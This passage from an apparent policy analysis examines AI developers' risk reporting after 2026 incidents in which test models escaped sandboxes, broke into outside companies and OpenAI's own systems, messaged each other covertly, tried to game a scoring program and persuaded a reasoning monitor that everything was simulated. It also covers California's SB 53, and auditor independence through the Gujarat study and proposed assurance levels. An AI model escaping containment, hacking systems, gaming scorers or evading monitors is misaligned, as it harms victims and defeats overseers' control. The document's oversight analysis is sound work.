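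The April card for Mythos Preview went further. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers told the model to try to leave its sandbox. It succeeded, wrote to one of them and published details of what it had done. Readers therefore knew that the model could get out if asked, but Anthropic had never tested how a similar model would behave if it got out by accident during an exercise it could not finish. The company admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

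Anthropic had therefore identified the right kind of problem but underestimated how bad it could be. Reporting it was more useful than saying nothing, but a customer who read about price-fixing in a simulation could hardly have guessed that the same tendency might lead to a break-in at a real company.

Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0% on a test that Irregular designed, according to the appendix to Epoch AI's Mythos review. Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs. A run counts as a success only if the model completes a whole attack, so a score of 0% doesn't show that a model was no threat to computers, although a reader could easily take it that way.

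Yet in Google's case, the break-ins needed only basic techniques, and a model that fails every long and difficult attack can still get into a poorly protected system. Both companies may have reported their scores accurately. The models involved in the incidents may also differ from the ones tested, since Muse Spark 1.1 is a later version than the one Meta scored, and Google has named its model only as "Gemini". Even so, the test was too difficult for a low score to rule out the kind of harm that occurred.

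### First accounts that did not last

The companies also reported on the incidents afterwards, and later evidence contradicted parts of those reports. In July, Anthropic judged that its cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it said had "arguably reasonably" believed that they were in a simulation. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed both its security and the models. In September, it called the models' behaviour misaligned and said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements about what it believed.

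Anthropic explained the change with experiments that restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and altered the evidence it received. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model's output included more admissions that it might do harm, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

In July, Anthropic had also taken some comfort from its newest model, which stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. The same model continued in most of the reruns, so the single good outcome may have been luck rather than progress.

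OpenAI's first account, given in July, also needed correcting. It said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a test. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records and found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the groups' findings, also says that most of the agents already had the right answer.

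The reported extent of the incident also grew. OpenAI's first announcement concerned only Hugging Face. A week later, the company added that the models had used accounts on four other services. The August report also described how agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

An early statement with mistakes may still be better than a late, accurate one, because defenders can act on it sooner. OpenAI labelled its findings preliminary, and Anthropic promised updates. But the first announcements, which got much of the news coverage, made Anthropic's models look better and OpenAI's incident look narrower than the evidence now supports.

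### Telling a wrong forecast from a dishonest one

Later events can show that a company's forecast was wrong, but they cannot alone show that it was dishonest. A forecast is dishonest if the company did not believe it, or left out something it knew that would have changed the reader's mind. To judge that, an outsider has to find out what the company knew when it published.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the company's technical report to describe what some OpenAI staff knew before the breach. In late May, a team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with that failure did not know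 about the message system or understand its importance.

This closely resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". But this is the company's own account, and a company has an obvious reason to prefer a story about poor communication to one about managers who knew and did nothing. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to keep internal documents, which could show who knew what.

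Anthropic's failure was simpler, because the evidence was in files that nobody had read. The company released Mythos 5 in June and discovered the model's break-in on 24 July. The break-in happened in a type of test that Anthropic runs before releases, so a record of it probably existed when the model's system card came out. If so, the card left out an important fact without anyone deciding to hide it.

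The files were easy to miss because Anthropic generally had automated tools review only a sample of its test records after the tests had run. Six of the 141,006 runs contained a break-in, so a random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. The July search also missed a group of records, so the January case went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and says it found nothing else as serious.

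Better monitoring may not completely solve this. Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but it missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A company that relies on such a tool could publish a falsely reassuring report in good faith.

If there were many forecasts, outsiders could check whether the errors tended to favour the company, as researchers did with German banks. Anthropic's July explanation erred in the company's favour, but Anthropic published the correction itself six weeks later, without softening it much. By then it had also invited METR to examine the records, so it may have expected someone else to correct the account if it did not. One or two cases are far too few to distinguish these motives, and no public evidence shows that any of the four companies published a risk statement it knew to be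 false.

Companies could make the pattern easier to find by giving probabilities instead of statements like "We consider the risk low," which fit nearly any outcome. If several companies published estimates such as "We think there is a 2% chance that a model will reach the open internet during this year's tests," someone could compare those estimates with what happened over several years.

### Who decided what the public would hear

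The incidents provide some of the best evidence that AI companies will report damaging facts about themselves. Anthropic is the clearest example. No victim had complained, the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing, and no regulator was asking. In the incentive model, detection was unlikely and silence seemed to have little downside. Anthropic nevertheless looked for incidents, stopped its hacking tests, told the victims and published an account within a week of finding the incidents. It later released the record of the most embarrassing run.

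The other disclosures are less impressive given the chance of getting caught. OpenAI disclosed its part quickly, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI's part might well have come out anyway. Meta disclosed its incident after two competitors had disclosed theirs, when another disclosure would attract less attention. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as "very brief and vague". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

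Google waited the longest to disclose. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses it in the headline of keeping the incidents quiet "for months". That is true counting from May, but Google may not have known about them then. In The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Irregular says all the laboratories concerned were informed in late July. Counting from then, Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, though it did make sure the three companies knew. During those weeks its competitors were answering questions about nearly identical events, and a reader could reasonably have assumed Google had nothing to report.

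The sequence fits the prediction that companies are more honest when they are more likely to be caught, though Anthropic is a partial exception. It would fit less well if Google had other reasons to wait, such as a request from the victims. The section "What happened when California made companies' own safety rules binding" covers whether any of the companies had a legal duty to report. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations for tests of the most advanced models.

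Outsiders also see only the incidents that somebody found and chose to reveal. If two laboratories each have ten break-ins, but only one reads its test records and reports all ten, the other looks safer. Anthropic fills more of the table above than any other company partly because it searched so many records, so comparing incident counts would make it look worse for having searched. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results. That number is a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

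Victims can reveal some of the rest, as Hugging Face did, but only if they notice. Employees can too, although OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made some of them more cautious (see "Whether outside auditors make reports more accurate").

Even an outside investigation depends on what the company lets the investigators see. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research the records of about 1,300 agents, including the models' reasoning, and METR praised OpenAI for setting a good precedent. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, the period of the attack on Hugging Face. This left out the missed warnings of May and June and the last days of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of those events. Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the agents' instructions, which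 would help outsiders judge how far the test itself had encouraged the agents' behaviour.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and study the training data. AISI, the government tester that caught its own mistake within days, also plans to have METR review its case.

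## What happened when California made companies' own safety rules binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law to make AI developers follow their own safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies still assess their own models and write their own safety frameworks, but they must follow the frameworks they publish or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation.

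### What the Act requires

The Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million a year. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Tern's refund problem would therefore fall outside the Act, whatever the company's size.

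According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a large developer's framework must cover independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response, among other things. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, the company must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's outline, adds that large developers must report risk assessments to the state and protect whistleblowers.

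A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the Act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so a campaign group that spots a violation can publicise it but can't take the company to court.

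The Act is therefore strongest against misreporting. Non-disclosure is now unlawful where the Act requires a report. Silent revision is riskier, but a company can still justify a new version in general terms without listing every change. Selective reporting is still fairly easy, because the company chooses its own tests and writes its own summary of the results.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

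The first public accusation came about five weeks after the Act took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do.

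Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, which graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that it didn't need them because they apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

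OpenAI also conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Anyone can read the framework and judge whether it sets one condition or two. If OpenAI is right that it sets two, outsiders also need to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, which is much harder to check. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion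 that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though a high rank doesn't show how much autonomy counts as "long-range".

The way OpenAI clarified the rule seems to me the weakest part of its defence, whichever reading is correct.

A safety rule does little to constrain a company that can interpret it in the same document that announces the model the rule might have held back. The Act required OpenAI to publish a revised framework with a justification if its explanation changed the rule, but required nothing if the explanation only clarified what OpenAI had always meant. This is a poor example of misreporting because OpenAI stated its interpretation openly. The more serious possibility is that it failed to follow its own framework.

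The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Three models without published risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the framework that California's Act requires. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. The new document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

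OpenAI sorts models into tiers 1 to 3 for every risk except manipulation. A model in tier 2 for loss of control, for example, handles long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by a monitor that reads its reasoning.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Act three more times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had assigned no published tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. If a court counted each model as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

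OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the Act. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level.

OpenAI's wording in the May framework is weaker than the promise Forlini describes, which is to give each new model a tier in each of the four categories.

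| What OpenAI wrote in May | What it published with the models | What could show a broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| It estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | No tiers | Internal records showing that it used no tiers when it could have |
| It reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk | No mention of the tiers | Internal records of the release decision |
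| It publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches | Assessments under the Preparedness Framework, with no section on loss of control | The system cards |
| It "may" ask outside experts for input | Not part of the complaint | Hardly anything |

OpenAI never expressly promised to publish a tier. It had no tiers for manipulation, so the text does not support that part of the accusation. Readers can roughly infer the tier for cyberattacks, because the abilities OpenAI lists under tier 3 closely resemble those that put Astra at "critical".

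The accusation is much stronger on loss of control. OpenAI wrote in May that it currently estimates how likely and how severe harm from loss of control would be, and that it publishes details of its assessments at launch. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, so the results OpenAI published under it don't include one. Either OpenAI made the assessment and didn't publish the details, or it didn't make one.

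OpenAI has two possible defences. It called most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and warned that they might change substantially. It could also argue that a test for deception, for example, counts as a detail of the assessment even without a heading that mentions loss of control. A court might accept this, but on the public evidence OpenAI still has not disclosed how it rated Astra's chances of escaping human control, and it may have broken a promise by not doing so.

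### Why the break-ins were not reportable

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. The Act counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result
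- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt in the summer's break-ins, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the last item could plausibly apply, since OpenAI's agents had bypassed its controls and were looking for ways to make a scoring program accept cheating, which is arguably a form of deception. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the attack on Hugging Face to be below the threshold.

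According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the similar cases at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the Act either. The same reasoning seems to cover Google's case, so its seven weeks of public silence probably broke no deadline under the Act. Anthropic published its account without this law requiring it to.

The definition is also weak because the company is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. OpenAI says in its May framework that it analyses incidents to decide whether they meet the criteria for outside reporting. If OpenAI wrongly decides that an incident doesn't meet them, the state may never hear of it.

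In August OpenAI asked California to extend the Act to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to it. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

The amendment would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents reached five customer datasets. It would probably not have covered the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems, because those systems do not belong to a third party. It also would not clearly have covered the warning signs of May and June, such as agents leaving messages for one another. The amendment would still be an improvement. It would also be a relatively small burden on OpenAI, since the company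 had already disclosed its worst known case and its competitors would have to meet the same standard.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho's publication, Mission Local, that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

The state went to court over the break-ins, but mainly under older laws. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, the two grounds listed at the top of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so the total would depend on how a court counted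 violations. The state also wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, and any profits OpenAI made from them.

The lawsuit bears directly on honest reporting. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it failed to follow its own internal policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's May framework contains an assurance of this type: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." (Egress here means outgoing connections.)

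That sentence could be true even though agents later escaped, because OpenAI could have used a sandbox that failed. Such statements would be harder to defend if OpenAI kept making them after some of its staff found agents with forbidden internet access in late May. The court would need to establish who knew what, and when.

The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that no study of public documents could have found. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, or about a third.

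The gap is good evidence of non-disclosure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI reported selectively. The 80 may include trivial cases or cases OpenAI found after its last public report, and a company has no general duty to publish every failed test. The reporting would be selective if the 27 were the milder or more flattering cases. Outsiders can't tell whether they were because, according to the state, OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about the full set.

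OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He didn't dispute either count in the quoted statement.

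By early December 2026, no court had ruled on these allegations, and the attorney general had not announced any finding or fine under SB 53 for any of the four models.

### What the state can check

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the Act. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. The hope is that this will produce the evidence that later laws need.

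*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the Act provides no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The first year mostly supports ARI's view. A campaign group made all the public complaints about the four models, working from published documents. The state began its own investigation only after Hugging Face announced a break-in. A subpoena then produced the count of more than 80 incidents, which shows that the state can get information no outsider has. But according to the complaint, the rest of OpenAI's response was largely public material, blog posts and redacted messages. German bank supervisors had much better access and still missed the banks' low estimates.

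*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) reports that Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In September he also said his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His mention of Anthropic is the only public sign of official interest in how a developer other than OpenAI is complying.

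The Carnegie group says California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the matter, but the group's call for stronger checks is still fairly persuasive because it would mean more work for each of them.

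### The cheapest way to comply

A law that punishes broken promises can also discourage companies from making them. In the incentive model, a delay cost the developer $20 million and a fine at most $1 million. If that developer has promised not to release an AI model that is too good at hacking, it can delay the launch, break the promise, or rewrite the rule beforehand, as Tern did with its limit on false refund promises. Rewriting the rule requires only some lawyers' time and a published justification.

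For a company that cares only about money, rewriting the rule is the cheapest choice. The Act at least forces the company to do so publicly, which is better than a secret breach, though the model is no safer.

Some companies' documents fit this pattern. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave California a framework full of phrases like "where appropriate" and "may", and kept its more specific cybersecurity levels in its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. If so, those promises may be harder for the state to enforce, although a false statement about them could still be unlawful. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty in June 2026.

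This evidence does not prove that the Act caused the change. OpenAI wrote its May framework for the European Union's code of practice as well as for California, and companies were loosening their frameworks before 2026. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for weakening its promise to pause. The Act has not obviously made revisions more open, since the rate of silent revisions was no lower after it took effect.

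The complaints can't show how common violations are, because they come from one campaign group and concern one company. A developer with a vaguer framework would also be harder to accuse, so a year without complaints about a company might mean only that it had promised very little. But the complaints do show that a binding rule can bring out useful information even without a fine. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it interprets its own safeguards, and it admitted that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

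New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Any of these states could make vague promises less attractive by setting a minimum for what a framework must contain, such as a numerical limit for each risk or an outside test before release. The Carnegie group treats how much detail to require as one of the main choices California still has to make. Too little detail leaves nothing to enforce, while too much would write into law tests that a new model can make obsolete within months.

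## Whether outside auditors make reports more accurate

California lets AI companies assess their own models and investigates only if something makes it suspicious. An outside auditor's report may be no better than the company's own if the company chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

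### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires an auditor, who should visit three times, measure the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An auditor could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for submitting a false report.

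Audit prices suggested that many auditors took few measurements. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but factories paid 24,000 on average. Regulators, auditors and people at the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues divided them at random. In one group, 240 factories went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

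- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

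Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the factories that hired their own auditors. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges' readings from that period.

| Readings | Factory hires the auditor | Researchers assign the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
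| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |

Auditors hired by the factories overstated compliance by 29 percentage points, while assigned auditors overstated it by about 5, a fall of roughly 80%. Even the assigned auditors reported too many readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a false reading keeps the factory out of trouble without looking suspiciously low. The reform therefore greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it.

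In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when working under the new rules. The difference between the systems was therefore not simply due to honest firms volunteering for the new one.

### More accurate reports, somewhat cleaner factories

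About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the factories where they had assigned the auditor. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group contributed to the result, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

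The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It changed so little because the dirtiest factories did most of the cleaning up and many of them remained over the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was slightly over the limit.

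Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed what factories did mainly where the regulator punished what the reports revealed. If delaying a launch would cost an AI developer $20 million and the fine could be at most $1 million, the developer might accept a damning audit and release the model anyway. The audit would still help customers and the public, who would know about the model's problems.

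### Which of the four changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because there were too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment of auditors, the central fund, the repeat visits or the bonus.

The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. This suggests the bonus helped, although something else may have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that, under the old system, a factory's auditor reported more accurately after a college made a surprise visit to the factory.

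The researchers argue that each change would have been weak alone. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. If auditors were checked but factories still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And an auditor assigned at random for 24,000 rupees could not have afforded the laboratory tests. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not show it.

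The repeat visits can be a strong deterrent even though most audits are not repeated. If each visit has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents the results of one visit will probably get away with it, but if the auditor invents ten, there is about an 89% chance that a college will repeat at least one of them.

### Why AI evaluators have a similar problem

An AI company can hire an evaluator known for leniency and switch to another after a bad report, as the factories did. It also controls how much of the model the evaluator sees. Suppose Tern pays a laboratory to test its refund chatbot, which makes false promises in 3% of conversations with polite test customers and 12% of those with furious ones. The laboratory could defend testing with either group, but if it wants Tern's business next year, it has a reason to choose the polite customers.

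*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outside testing worked at the end of 2025. Most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer could. Those with more access generally worked under confidential contracts, which gave the company considerable say over what they tested, when they tested it, and what they published. Evaluators relied on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise found that outside checks of developers' compliance remain limited.

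### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including models that only staff use, and to state how much confidence each audit deserves. Their proposal defines four levels of confidence, because a customer who reads only that a model "passed an audit" can't tell whether two people tried it for two weeks or a team spent a year inside the company.

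| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment |
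| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test records; past incidents; interviews with staff from several departments | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its own release rule | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, including its weights; any document or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
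| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus checks on hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Level 2 audits would do the most to address the problems with AI companies' reports. A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, while a level 2 auditor can find out whether the company published only its favourable results, which readers of a system card can't do. A level 2 auditor could also have examined the internal records behind OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It would take a level 3 or 4 audit to rule out a lie that the company was determined to conceal.

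Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for every developer whose models are within a year of the best, and said the leading companies should reach level 2 soon. They thought level 2 would be practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

The Gujarat experiment points to a weakness in this plan. The proposal doesn't require someone other than the audited company to pay until level 3, so the company could still choose and pay its auditor at the two lower levels, which most audits would use. Brundage and colleagues want safeguards, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They admit that a fixed fee is not enough, since the auditor may still hope for more work.

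They list several other sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none because evidence on how well they work is limited. The Gujarat study is fairly good evidence for the regulator's fund, at least when the audited company doesn't choose its auditors and someone else repeats some of their work. The organisers of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot took a small step towards assigning auditors by matching companies with testers.

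Some of the proposal's 48 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out the audits. This is a reason to be cautious about its case for a larger auditing industry, but not about its warnings on independence, because acting on those would make auditors' work harder.

### What OpenAI's reviewers could publish

The most detailed public account of an outside review's terms in 2026 is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns the attack on Hugging Face. In it, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

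OpenAI did not pay for the review, but it gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records and run experiments. METR says its policy is to refuse payment for such assessments, so it avoids one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced.

OpenAI had more control over the subject and the text. It set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. According to Redwood Research, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The two reports came out on the same day, and the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, so their work does not endorse it.

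OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It used this right to limit direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The reviewers paraphrased some of the rest. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but the reviewers' statement is better than OpenAI's word alone.

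METR still felt pressure to please companies. It says in a footnote that it depends on good relations with them and worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. Few auditors admit to such influence, and METR's admission shows that an unpaid reviewer can feel some of the same pressure as a paid one.

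Even so, the review's findings were unfavorable to OpenAI. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the review showed the incident was much larger than people had believed. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had planned for two days of work, but when the reviewers complained that their data was incomplete, it cooperated by inviting them back twice and giving them fuller records.

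The review lacked a second opinion. The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In Gujarat, a college might have repeated the work, but here a second team would need the same confidential records, and OpenAI would decide whether to provide them.

The security firm CrowdStrike also took part. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as one of the external advisers OpenAI engaged both to validate key findings and to help improve its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would keep those two jobs separate, because a firm that sells advice to a company has a reason not to upset that company.

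### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

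Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which was reviewing the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

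The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who have embarrassed it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy said and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, none of which is in the AP's report.

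The effect on future audits depends only partly on who is right. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who don't know exactly what led to the dismissals may tell the next evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI, in turn, can't give outsiders access to its most sensitive work if it doesn't trust its staff to follow the rules.

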